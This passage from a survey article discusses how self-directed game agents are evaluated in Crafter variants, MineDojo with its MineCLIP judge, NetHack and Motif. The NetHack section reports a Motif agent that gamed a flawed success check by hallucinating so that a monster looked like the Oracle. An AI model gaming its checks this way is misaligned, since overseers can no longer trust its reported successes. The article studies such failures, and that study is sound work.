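The simplest language-model agent, ReAct, had GPT-4 alternate between reasoning and acting. Its prompt listed the 22 achievements and included a warning that some rules differed from Minecraft's. For comparison, the researchers trained DreamerV3 in each world for a million steps and tested a DreamerV3 agent that had trained only in ordinary Crafter. The table shows the agents' Crafter scores.

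| Rules changed | GPT-4 | DreamerV3, trained in that world | DreamerV3, trained in ordinary Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Terrain | 7.6% | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| Dependencies | 4.6% | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Terrain and dependencies | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Survival and dependencies | 1.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
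| All three | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

With all three kinds of rules changed, GPT-4's score fell by almost 90%. Much of that drop may be because the world was harder, since the DreamerV3 agent trained there also did worse, scoring 72% lower than in ordinary Crafter. The world with altered survival rules and dependencies is better evidence that GPT-4's existing knowledge no longer fitted the game. After training in each world, DreamerV3 scored slightly higher there than in ordinary Crafter, while GPT-4's score fell from 8.0% to 1.3%.

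When Tang and colleagues put that world's rules in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. The model could use unfamiliar rules fairly well once it had read them, but it was bad at discovering them. Similarly, SPRING did well after reading about Crafter.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a 72-question quiz on ordinary Crafter, and it answered 81% correctly. This was a later version of GPT-4 than the one SPRING used, so its training data might have included text about the game by then, or it might have guessed from its knowledge of Minecraft.

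The GPT-4 ReAct agent could see only a short stretch of its recent history, which would make the test hard even for a good learner. Tang and colleagues therefore built an agent that stored successful plans and rules it inferred from experience over five practice episodes. It scored 13.0% in ordinary Crafter, but only 2.1% when survival rules and dependencies were changed and 0.6% when everything was changed. They estimated that the stored rules covered at most 28% of the true ones.

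Some of its mistakes show old knowledge overriding new evidence. The agent once mined a diamond by accident and received coal, then recorded the rule that mining diamonds gives diamonds. An agent with a library of plans but no list of rules made a similar mistake in a world where wood comes from grass. It got wood by accidentally mining grass, but saved a plan to mine a tree.

Skilled Crafter players did much better. After five practice episodes, they earned rewards of 16 to 18 in the altered worlds, where 22 achievements were available. They also knew the ordinary game well, so knowing it doesn't have to prevent a player from learning altered rules.

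ELLM did worse in the altered worlds too, although its agent learned by trial and error. Its reward fell from 5.0 in ordinary Crafter to 1.0 when all three kinds of changes were made. A language model's suggestions can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goals, even if the agent can learn.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may adapt much better, so the 2024 scores are more useful as a guide to running this kind of test than as evidence of what current agents can do. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) used Mars to test a language-model agent that checks each proposed action against a learned model of how the world works.

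Failures on Mars are also hard to interpret, even with newer models, because its altered rules make prior knowledge misleading. An agent may fail because it can't learn or because it relies on what it has read. Keeping the rules but giving the items meaningless names, as Brändle and colleagues did in their scrambled version of Little Alchemy, would remove the help of prior knowledge without misleading the agent.

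### Whether recalled goals are human goals

One could object that people use prior knowledge too. Most of the people in the free-play study of Crafter had already played Minecraft, and a child who looks for wood because she knows what it is for still has a goal of her own. If human goals vary largely because of language and culture, as Colas and colleagues argue, learning goals from human writing could be a good way for agents to acquire goals relevant to people.

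This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Voyager's goals merely because GPT-4 had read about Minecraft. It doesn't show that the agent discovered those goals, and whether they resemble people's goals still has to be tested. The achievement counts here are little evidence that they do. SPRING's digest included the objectives, and BALROG and Mars listed the achievements in their prompts, so unlocking them mainly shows that the models could follow instructions.

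Voyager chose its tasks more freely, but its prompt excluded building and planting, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare its choices with those of human players. Molinaro and colleagues' potion game is a reason not to assume they would match. A fairer test would let the model propose any task, without giving it the achievement list or asking for diversity, and compare its proposals with what people say they want to do.

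Recalled goals may also stop making sense when the world changes. In one Mars world, GPT-4 kept looking for a tree to get wood, although it could have mined nearby stone by hand. Finding a tree first is sensible in ordinary Crafter, but a person who had learned the new rules would want something else.

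## MineDojo: thousands of tasks and a learned judge

Crafter's 22 achievements leave out bridges and shelters, and Voyager's prompt ruled out building. An obvious remedy is a much longer list drawn from what players do. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) compiled more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks and trained a model, MineCLIP, to judge the ones that code can't easily check.

### What the list contains

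MineDojo has 1,581 Programmatic tasks, which come with coded success checks, and 1,560 Creative tasks, which don't. A separate task is to defeat the Ender dragon, which counts as beating the game, though Fan and colleagues note that many players skip it.

The Programmatic tasks fall into four groups: Survival, Harvest (obtaining materials and objects), Tech Tree (crafting and using better tools) and Combat. None of them is about building. Survival has only two tasks, so an average over all 1,581 would give it about 0.1% of the weight, although every player has to stay alive.

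Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of the Creative tasks themselves, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. They took another 1,042, or two-thirds of the total, from YouTube tutorials. The language model GPT-3 generated the remaining 302 after seeing examples from the first two sources.

### How a Programmatic task works

A Programmatic task has five parts, *T* = (*G*, 𝒢, *I*, *f_S*, *f_R*). *G* is the goal in English, 𝒢 is a set of hints, and *I* describes the starting conditions. The success check *f_S* reads the state of the game and returns 1 or 0. Only a few tasks have the last part, *f_R*, which rewards progress along the way.

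In one task, the goal is "milk a cow". The agent starts with an empty bucket, and a cow, a sheep and a pig are nearby. It succeeds if it collects milk and fails if it acts on the wrong animal. The optional reward at each step is

r_t = 10 · max(d_(t−1) − d_t, 0) + 200 · [milk collected]

where d_t is the shortest distance to a cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and the bracket equals 1 when it collects the milk and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets three blocks closer than ever before earns 30 points. It can't earn more by walking back and forth, because only a new shortest distance counts.

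The success check is about as trustworthy as Crafter's, since it also reads the game's internal state. Writing these checks and rewards takes work, so Fan and colleagues used templates to produce most of the variety in the tasks.

### Many entries, fewer skills

Fan and colleagues created the Harvest and Combat tasks by combining every target with every starting inventory and set of world conditions, then removing impossible combinations. One task is to fight a zombie pigman in the Nether, one of Minecraft's other worlds, with a diamond sword, a shield and full diamond armour.

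This makes a plain count of completed tasks hard to interpret. Suppose a list combines ten monsters, five sets of equipment and six kinds of terrain to make 300 tasks. An agent that can fight only zombies, but with any equipment on any terrain, completes 30 of them. An agent that can beat all ten monsters, but only with the best equipment on flat ground, completes ten. The first agent's count is three times the second's, even though it has one robust skill rather than ten fragile ones.

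The variants are still useful, because agents often fail when small details change. When Fan and colleagues moved their agents to unfamiliar terrain, weather and lighting, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 55.9%, while success at milking them barely changed. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with GROOT, an agent that learns a task from a video. Its progress score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50 when they moved the bed from an open plain into a house. Sometimes GROOT walked out of the house or tried to use a chest instead of the bed. Researchers could report separately how many distinct targets an agent can handle and how many variants of each.

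### Tasks taken from players' videos

The YouTube tasks are the most promising part of the list for judging what people care about. Fan and colleagues searched for playlists of Minecraft tutorials and guides and filtered out low-quality videos. An annotator then decided from each video's title alone, usually within seconds, whether it might make a task. If a title was accepted, an annotator could watch the whole video and then reject it, use its title as the goal or rewrite its description. Two of the resulting tasks are making an automated mining machine and growing a cactus up to the sky.

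Somebody chose to do each of these things and thought other people would want to learn how, which is better evidence of human interest than a designer's guess. However, tutorials are a biased sample of play. They favour projects that need explaining and look good on video, and probably underrepresent activities like wandering around with a friend. Fan and colleagues also favoured videos with English transcripts and dropped those with fewer than 100 views.

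The list also doesn't show how much people care about each task, so growing a tall cactus counts as much as building a house. Fan and colleagues released the videos' view and like counts, which researchers could use to weight the tasks, although a video on a popular channel can get many views whatever the task.

Zheng and colleagues also found near-duplicate tasks, such as "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal". They considered other tasks impossible even for people, including building a working calculator from redstone (Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring) and a life-sized replica of one's own house. Dedicated players do build such things, though they may need days. Leaving these tasks out makes a benchmark more practical but removes some of players' most ambitious projects.

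Zheng and colleagues compiled their own list of 3,452 tasks in 41 subcategories. They drew on earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft wiki, and brainstorming with language models and players from a university club. They also generated tasks automatically from the game's data, such as "craft item X" for every item that players can craft. This covers crafting very thoroughly, but it also increases crafting's share of the tasks for reasons unrelated to players' interests.

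A longer list therefore improves coverage but doesn't solve the problem. Tutorials and item tables are convenient sources of tasks, but nobody has shown that they represent Minecraft play as a whole.

### How MineCLIP learns to match video to words

MineCLIP builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches text. Fan and colleagues searched transcripts of narrated Minecraft videos for the names of creatures, blocks and items. They extracted a passage of speech and a video clip of up to 16 seconds around each match, which gave them 640,000 pairs.

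MineCLIP converts 16 frames of a clip into one list of numbers and the text into another. Training moves each clip's numbers closer to those of its own transcript and further from those of other transcripts. If players often mention shearing a sheep while they do it, the model learns what shearing looks like without anyone labelling the clips. Fan and colleagues trained one version that averages the frames and another that uses a technique called attention to take their order into account.

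To reward an agent, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the goal and several wrong descriptions. For "shear a sheep", the wrong ones might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If *P* is the probability the model assigns to the goal and *N* is the number of descriptions, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four descriptions, blind guessing would give a probability of 0.25, so a probability of 0.70 earns 0.45 and one of 0.20 earns nothing.

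This worked well for moving animals but badly for stationary objects. An agent trained to find a nether portal, with the raw probability as its reward, could learn to stare at the portal without going closer, because the view already matched the words. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in probability, r_t = P_t − P_(t−1). These rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so an agent earns nothing more by continuing to stare.

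### Agreement with human judges

MineCLIP's scores can also be used to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Fan and colleagues averaged the scores over each recording and clustered the averages into a high group and a low group. A recording counted as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the two groups' centres.

MineDojo tested this on four Creative tasks, with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of each, labelled by people. It then used five more complex tasks, with 50 YouTube clips of each and a set of clips that didn't show the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of real successes it finds. A perfect judge scores 100.

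| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
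| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

The first four results are excellent, but those tasks are simple. Finding an ocean and finding a portal count as Creative only because the simulator doesn't record where these things are. Agreement was much worse for houses, one of the most obvious things people like to build in Minecraft. If half the clips showed someone building a house, answering "yes" every time would score 66.7, slightly better than either version of MineCLIP. Fan and colleagues don't give the actual proportion, and they describe MineCLIP as a proof of concept.

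A judge can score very well on a balanced test and still be unreliable when successes are rare. Suppose a judge passes every real success and 5% of failures. On a test with 100 successes and 100 failures, its F1 score is about 98. But if an agent succeeds in only 1% of episodes, the judge passes about 6% of them, and only about one in six of those passes is correct. Self-directed agents will rarely succeed at most tasks on a long list, so false passes matter a great deal.

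### Using the list on self-directed agents

The agents that Fan and colleagues trained weren't self-directed, because each received its goal as a sentence. They trained on only 12 tasks. For the eight Programmatic tasks, the reward combined MineCLIP's score with the coded success check. For the four Creative tasks, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward and also judged the results.

By that measure, agents trained with the attention version laid carpet in 97.6% of episodes. They started with carpets in their inventory, and an agent that had learned to produce misleading video could also have scored well. People would need to watch recordings of the trained agents to rule this out. These success rates show that agents can learn assigned tasks from MineCLIP's reward, but they don't show which goals an agent would choose.

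MineDojo's list could provide evidence about self-directed agents if researchers kept it out of training and tuning. The simplest way is to let an agent explore, then assign it tasks from the list. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) did something similar in *SIMA 2* with an agent trained on human play in other games. They kept Minecraft out of the agent's game training and tested it on 50 Programmatic tasks, with 15 starting situations for each. The underlying model, Gemini, had already learned a lot about Minecraft, and the agent received an instruction for every task. This is a good test of whether skills transfer to a new game, but it doesn't test the agent's own goals.

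Alternatively, researchers could let the agent explore freely and check which tasks it completed. The list would then be much shorter than 1,581, because many Programmatic tasks differ only in their starting conditions, which free exploration doesn't assign. For example, "get wool when you start with shears" and "get wool when you start with nothing" would become the same task.

The Creative tasks would have the opposite problem. If a judge compared a recording with all 1,560 descriptions and wrongly passed 1% of them, it would credit the agent with about 16 things it hadn't done. An agent that did nothing of note could therefore seem to have a wide range of interests. Scoring a random agent with the same judge would give some idea of how large this error is.

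### Later judges and what they get right

Newer judges use general vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and video. In the 2025 version of *MCU*, OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes criteria for a task, then grades a recording on six qualities: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It receives one frame in every 30 and scores each quality from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

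To test this judge, Zheng and colleagues asked 20 expert players to assess 500 recordings of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. In one test, the players saw two recordings of the same task and said which was better. Dropping ties and pairs in which both were bad left 236 pairs. The next table gives F1 scores for picking the better recording.

| Type of task | MineCLIP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
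| Survival | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Building | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| Crafting | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Mining | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Exploring | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP did worse here than random guessing, which would score about 50 if each recording were equally likely to be the better one. Its near-perfect results in the earlier test evidently don't carry over to different tasks and questions. GPT-4o did much better overall, but it only matched MineCLIP on mining and was weak on crafting, where two smaller models beat it.

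The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement is the average F1 score over all six qualities. The score for task progress, the quality closest to success, is 84.0. Both figures exclude cases where people saw no clear winner, which are presumably harder to judge.

The other test used ratings of single recordings. Over 227 ratings, GPT-4o's scores for task progress correlated with people's at 0.78, compared with 0.83 between different people. For creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. But when people disagree this much about creativity, a single score hides some of the disagreement. The SIMA Team deals with this by collecting five human ratings of each video when there is no coded check.

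The results also include VPT, an agent that made progress on tasks it wasn't pursuing. It learned to play by imitating people in videos and takes no instructions. On the standard set of 100 tasks in the easier setting, VPT scored 29.1% for task progress, while STEVE-1, which received written instructions, scored 31.4%. VPT even did slightly better on a group of navigation tasks (0.75 to 0.73). Instructions mattered more for specific tasks such as digging dirt, where STEVE-1 scored 0.85 and VPT scored 0.30.

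### New sources of error

MineCLIP's training data is one source of error. *LiFT* (2023), which uses foundation models to teach an agent without hand-written rewards, found that MineCLIP's reward fluctuated with irrelevant changes in the picture, and that smoothing and clipping the reward were crucial for learning. The paper also notes that the speech in many of the YouTube videos doesn't match what is on screen, probably because players chat or describe what they plan to do next. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) retrained MineCLIP on better-matched videos and got higher success rates, except on easy tasks that the original already handled well.

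The way an agent moves can also affect its score. Fan and colleagues found that MineCLIP's reward was much less reliable when their agents moved the camera jerkily, because its training videos mostly showed people moving smoothly, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes in behaviour. A judge like this could underrate a self-directed agent that does something worthwhile in an unfamiliar way.

A judge that works from images can also miss events that code would detect. *WindowsWorld*, a 2026 test of agents that operate office software, compared a vision-language judge with two people on 518 intermediate checkpoints and found strong agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). But the judge wrongly passed some steps when another window hid the program's true state, and wrongly failed some when the correct state appeared only briefly.

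Similar errors could easily occur in Minecraft, where the inventory is usually hidden and crafting takes only a moment. In *MCU*, the game runs at 20 frames per second and GPT-4o sees one image every 1.5 seconds. This may partly explain its poor results on crafting, although the smaller models did better.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by using the learned model to guide the agent and code to decide whether it succeeded. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) rewards an agent when its smoothed MineCLIP score reaches a new high for the episode, but also gives the success reward only when the requested item enters the inventory. An agent might still waste time raising its MineCLIP score, but this wouldn't count as success.

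Code can also check more than MineDojo's division into Programmatic and Creative tasks suggests. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) provides 723 building instructions written by experts, all with coded checks. Such checks work when the instruction specifies clearly enough what to build. They wouldn't help when a self-directed agent builds something nobody asked for. A learned judge has its greatest advantage over code there, because it could recognise a bridge or a shelter even if no designer had written a rule for it.

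Coded checks also need some human oversight. To check its rule-based scores, *MineExplorer* (2026) had annotators watch recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 playing Minecraft and judge whether it had completed each milestone. The annotators also looked for missing steps and checked that each task was set up fairly.

In all these comparisons, people judged how well an agent had carried out a task, not whether the task was worth choosing. The difference matters more when a model also sets the goals. In one SIMA Team experiment, Gemini proposed tasks and provided the rewards while the agent taught itself new skills. The team collected human judgements of success to calibrate its reward models, but it would need separate ratings to find out whether people value the tasks Gemini proposes.

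## NetHack: hand-coded tasks, game milestones and human records

Collecting ratings of what agents do is expensive, but records of how people play already exist. A public server for the dungeon game NetHack holds recordings of more than five million human games. Researchers have scored NetHack agents on tasks the researchers wrote, on milestones the game records, and on the outcomes of human games that got equally far.

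NetHack is a 1987 game that draws its world with text characters. The player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, escapes through five extremely hard final levels, and offers the amulet to a god, which players call ascending. The program generates a new dungeon each game, and a character who dies stays dead. People often need years to learn to win.

### The seven tasks

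In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) made the game available to learning agents and defined seven tasks.

| Task | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | Reaching the stairs down to the next level (100 points) |
| Pet | Reaching those stairs with the starting pet alongside (100 points) |
| Eat | Each increase in the character's nutrition |
| Gold | Each piece of gold collected |
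| Scout | Each newly revealed square of the map (1 point) |
| Score | Each increase in the game's own score |
| Oracle | Reaching the Oracle, a character found between levels five and nine (1,000 points) |

The researchers chose all seven tasks as manageable steps within a game that no agent could win. NetHack already tracks score, gold and nutrition, so the researchers only had to turn those numbers into rewards. Stairs, pets and the Oracle are also part of the game, but the researchers decided that reaching them should count as success. They added the count of newly revealed squares themselves.

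Küttler and colleagues trained a separate agent for a billion steps on each task with each of four characters. They repeated the training with a bonus from RND, the curiosity method that Hafner tested in Crafter. The table shows how often agents completed the first two tasks and their average result on the score task, without and with the bonus.

| Character | Staircase | Pet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
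| Monk | 77% → 91% | 62% → 74% | 748 → 780 |
| Valkyrie | 75% → 91% | 63% → 82% | 573 → 647 |
| Wizard | 80% → 67% | 67% → 70% | 314 → 352 |
| Tourist | 50% → 57% | 26% → 49% | 11 → 219 |

The bonus usually helped on these tasks, and agents looking for gold also went deeper into the dungeon with it, but it consistently worsened results on the eat task. No agent with the bonus found the Oracle, and only one episode without it, played by a valkyrie, counted as a success.

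All these agents also received the task reward, so their results are weak evidence of what curiosity achieves by itself. When Küttler and colleagues trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, the agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the dungeon was the same every time. The researchers suspect that novelty is a poor guide in NetHack because almost everything is new, so an agent can keep finding new situations without getting better at the game.

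Success rates don't capture some of the most interesting behavior. Agents on the staircase task learned to kick down locked doors, although kicking a wall by mistake hurts the character and can kill it. Agents on the scout task went about as deep as those on the score task but fought less, so they had weaker characters and lower scores. The lower scores make these agents look worse, but human players sometimes go deep with weak characters deliberately, because the game generates more dangerous monsters for stronger ones.

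The eat task can also reward bad play. Players have to eat to avoid starving, but monks and tourists start with food and can earn reward by eating it all at once, which risks choking to death. Valkyries had to learn to hunt for food, and they survived the longest.

### From game score to milestones

Küttler and colleagues recommended the score task for comparing agents but warned that score is an imperfect measure of progress, since experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition where this became a problem. The competition ranked agents by number of wins, then by median score, and since no agent came close to winning, score decided the ranking. Many teams raised their scores at the expense of advancing through the dungeon. Some kept weak characters on the top level,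 away from dangerous monsters, where they probably starved more often.

The organisers suggested that a future competition might record achievements as checkpoints, as the player tournament Junethack does. An agent would then gain little by staying on the first level and killing rats. The competition report doesn't specify a list, but Küttler and colleagues name several places that would make harder tasks than finding the Oracle: Minetown, Mines' End, Medusa's Island, the Castle, Vlad's Tower and Moloch's Sanctum.

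Checkpoints like these would measure progress better than score, but nearly all of them would be useless for comparing the agents of 2021, which would have failed to reach most of them. A designer could add easier checkpoints, but would then have to make more decisions about what counts. The organisers also meant the checkpoints to steer agents towards winning. Trophies from a player tournament might be better evidence of what players enjoy, but checking this would still require asking the players or looking at which trophies they try to win.

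NetHack itself keeps several records that could serve as milestones:

- the current dungeon depth and the character's experience level, which rises mainly through fighting;
- the amount of gold and the game score;
- the types of object the player has discovered;
- a summary of the parts of the dungeon the player has explored;
- the voluntary challenges, called conducts, that the player has kept to so far.

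Of these, conducts are the most informative about human goals. They include eating only vegetarian or vegan food, eating nothing, and never killing a monster. Experienced players adopt them, often several at once, to make the game harder. The game doesn't require any of them, so a player who attempts a pacifist game has almost certainly chosen to.

But conducts would make a poor achievement list for agents on their own. A character that dies on its tenth turn without having eaten or killed anything has kept all the conducts just mentioned. An agent that does nothing would score very well, much as random play did on Crafter's "wake up" achievement. Keeping a conduct is impressive only if the player also gets far in the game, so a designer would have to combine conducts with some measure of progress. Even then, the record wouldn't show whether an agent was trying to keep a conduct.

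### Progress measured against human games

BALROG, the set of games for testing language models, has such a measure. Paglieri and colleagues used a dataset of human games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. Suppose 1,000 recorded games reached a certain level and 50 of them ended in ascension. Reaching that level would then be worth 5%. (These figures are only for illustration.)

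An agent gets credit for whichever of its two levels is worth more:

progress = max(p_D(d), p_X(x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, and x is its highest experience level. The functions p_D and p_X give the estimated chance that a human player who got that far went on to win. The first dungeon level and first experience level count as 0%, and ascending counts as 100%.

Paglieri and colleagues report that the best single run in their 2024 tests was by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model's five runs with images had a mean score of 0.48% and a standard error of 0.48%. The mean and standard error can be equal only if the other four runs scored zero, so the best run must have scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. This score means that about one in 42 human players who got that far went on to win. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average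 score, about 1.6%.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most recent results. It compared language models that chose individual game commands with models that chose from 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Each skill is a program that issues many commands. Across 14 models, average progress rose from 0.69% with individual commands to 1.98% with skills.

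They also trained two smaller models on NetHack. This table shows results for one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, and for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested without further training.

| Model and controls | Progress | Deepest level | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, individual commands | 1.78% | 1.5 | 233 |
| GPT-5, skills | 4.64% | 5.7 | 1,279 |
| Qwen, skills, untrained | 1.49% | 2.5 | 216 |
| Qwen, individual commands, trained | 1.94% | 1.5 | 335 |
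| Qwen, skills, trained | 5.25% | 5.9 | 1,016 |

The trained Qwen with skills first learned to imitate a larger model, then practised with changes in game score as its reward. It made slightly more progress than GPT-5 but scored lower, though both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Even these agents are still very far from winning. Cupiał and colleagues put a lot of human knowledge about NetHack into the skills and tested them partly by playing the game themselves, so the progress figures measure the model and its toolkit together.

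Unlike the Crafter score, BALROG's measure gives a milestone more credit if players who reach it are more likely to win. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which monsters or rooms matter, but its designers did have to choose which two quantities to track, and that choice affects the score.

An agent can therefore make progress without descending far. The trained Qwen that used individual commands made more progress than the untrained Qwen with skills, although it stayed closer to the surface, probably because it had learned to fight and gained experience levels. Fighting is a useful skill, but this is also roughly what the 2021 teams did when they kept their agents on the first dungeon level to raise their scores.

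The estimates also describe human players, who have usually collected decent equipment and learned which monsters to avoid by the time they reach, say, level 8. An agent that runs down every staircase gets the same credit for reaching that level, though it may be about to die. To find out whether 5% progress means a 5% chance of winning, researchers would need agents that sometimes win.

### Whether players care about winning

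Winning is a better standard than most because it's the game's goal and many players want to achieve it. They write long guides about how to win, and one player won 61 games in a row. BALROG's measure is sensible evidence for the claim that an agent is getting better at NetHack as the game defines it.

Progress in NetHack is weaker evidence that an agent's goals match what players care about. Experienced players seek out conducts, which are voluntary restrictions that make winning harder, and some try to win with the lowest possible score. NetHack is also about discovering secrets, such as that wearing a towel as a blindfold stops Medusa's gaze from turning the hero to stone. A player could spend an enjoyable evening finding out what objects do, die on level 4, and have made little progress.

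The progress formula gives no credit for visiting the Oracle, so an agent that seeks out the Oracle gets the same result as one that walks past. With skills, GPT-5 reached level 6 in 54% of games, but Cupiał and colleagues recorded it reaching the Oracle in only 6%. Players' chances of winning don't show whether they enjoy the visit.

The recordings could help answer such questions if researchers looked for unnecessary things that players often go out of their way to do, like visiting the Oracle or rescuing a pet. Researchers would have to separate these choices from mistakes and from actions that help with winning, but the result would be closer to a record of human interests. An agent that explores freely could then score well without trying to win.

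### Motif: rewards from a language model's preferences

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as another route to human interests. It trained agents on an intrinsic reward derived from the model's preferences between events. The model only compared short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens," and never played the game.

Motif works in three stages. First, an ordinary learning agent plays many games, and the researchers collect the messages it sees. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, compares these messages in pairs and picks the better one or declines to choose. The standard prompt includes a little guidance on good play, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon.

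Next, the researchers train a smaller network to assign each message a number, r, that reproduces these choices. The network's probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If "The door opens." has a value of 2 and a message about bumping into a wall has a value of 0, the predicted probability that Llama 2 chooses the door message is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the values until the probabilities fit Llama 2's choices as well as possible.

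Finally, a new agent plays the game and earns reward for the messages it causes to appear:

reward = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times message m has appeared in the episode, and ε is a threshold that removes low-valued messages. With β = 1, for example, the reward for a message is half as large the second time it appears and a third as large the third time. Like ELLM's rule against repeated goals, this reduction discourages the agent from fixating on one rewarding event.

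Like the ELLM agents that received only the reward, this agent has no goals in the strict sense. But its reward reflects some human knowledge. Opening a door has value even before the agent knows what lies behind it, as it would for a person.

Without any reward from the game, Motif's agent scored higher than an agent trained on the game score itself. It also killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The score-trained agent hurried downstairs before its character was strong enough. An agent trained on both rewards scored highest, but it died sooner than the one trained on Motif's reward alone. Klissarov and colleagues consider the behavior from Motif's reward more like human play, and found that Motif's agents were less likely to kill their own pets.

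A self-directed agent did well on a measure that wasn't its training target, which is unusually good evidence that a reward based on human writing can teach useful skills. The measure wasn't entirely independent, because the standard prompt mentioned maximizing the score, but the agent also did well when the researchers removed all hints about the game. Its messages still came from games played by an agent trained to maximize score, so the score had some influence even then.

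The agent's preferences were also easy to change. Adding one sentence to the prompt made an agent collect 106% more gold, and adding a different one made an agent kill 150% more monsters. A third, telling the model to prefer agents that go down the dungeon, increased descents by only 17%. Such steering is useful, but it means a person's wording partly determines what the agent seems to care about.

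### The Oracle that wasn't there

Klissarov and colleagues also tried the oracle task, in which agents had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Their agent received Motif's reward plus a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, and succeeded in about 30% of episodes. Agents trained on the task reward alone, or with RND, failed. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that Motif had taught an agent to explore deep into the dungeon.

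When the researchers watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Stay alive while the hallucination makes the monster look like one creature after another, until it looks like the Oracle.

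The check recorded a success when a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. During the hallucination, the other monster looked like the Oracle, so the check recorded a success even though the real Oracle was several levels below.

The count therefore was not evidence of human-relevant goals, because the listed event never occurred. Confirming that the event occurred is the first step in that inference, and usually the safest when the check is code, as it was here. But a coded check depends on the variable it reads, and this one read the character's distorted view of the world rather than what was actually there.

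A random baseline wouldn't have exposed the problem. Random play would almost never complete this routine, so the comparison would have made the 30% look more impressive. A repeat test would probably have confirmed the result, because the agent had learned a difficult skill it could perform again, though not the one named in the task. Recording the dungeon level at the moment of success would have been a much better test, since the Oracle never appears on a level shallower than five.

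The flaw also casts some doubt on the lone success in 2020. The valkyries in that test averaged a depth of only 1.1 levels, and the success rate alone doesn't show whether that one episode reached the real Oracle or its character ate something that triggered the flaw.

Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each produce acceptable behavior separately but bad behavior together. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the task reward led it to use those skills for the trick. The term fairly describes how the behavior arose, but the task reward was flawed from the start. Agents trained on it alone never got far enough to exploit the check.

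The researchers then reworded the prompt without much changing its meaning. An agent trained with the new version went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The new wording had changed the language model's preferences, which changed the reward and then the agent's whole strategy. It made no significant difference on the score task, so a researcher could easily have concluded from that task that the wording didn't matter.

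They also tried a corrected check that rejected any success during a hallucination. Motif still did well, though with a lower success rate.

This agent had a direct incentive to fool the check because it earned reward for passing it. A purely self-directed agent that never receives the achievement reward has no such incentive, though it might still trigger a faulty check by accident. The risk is greater for an autotelic agent that learns from its own success check. If that check counts a hallucinated Oracle as the real one, the agent will record the goal as reached and practise hallucinating.

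## LMA3: 69 listed goals and thousands of unlisted ones

To compare an agent's own goals with a designer's list, researchers need an agent whose goals they can read and a list it has never seen. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) met both conditions in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* with LMA3, an agent that invents goals in a simulated kitchen. They scored it on 69 goals of their own and also examined the thousands it invented.

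The kitchen is in CookingWorld, a text-only game. It has seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. In an episode of 25 steps, the agent can pick things up, open and close containers, and cut and cook food. Of the 143 possible actions, about 30 to 50 are available at any moment. Every episode starts with everything in the same place, and the same actions always have the same results.

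### How LMA3 gets its goals

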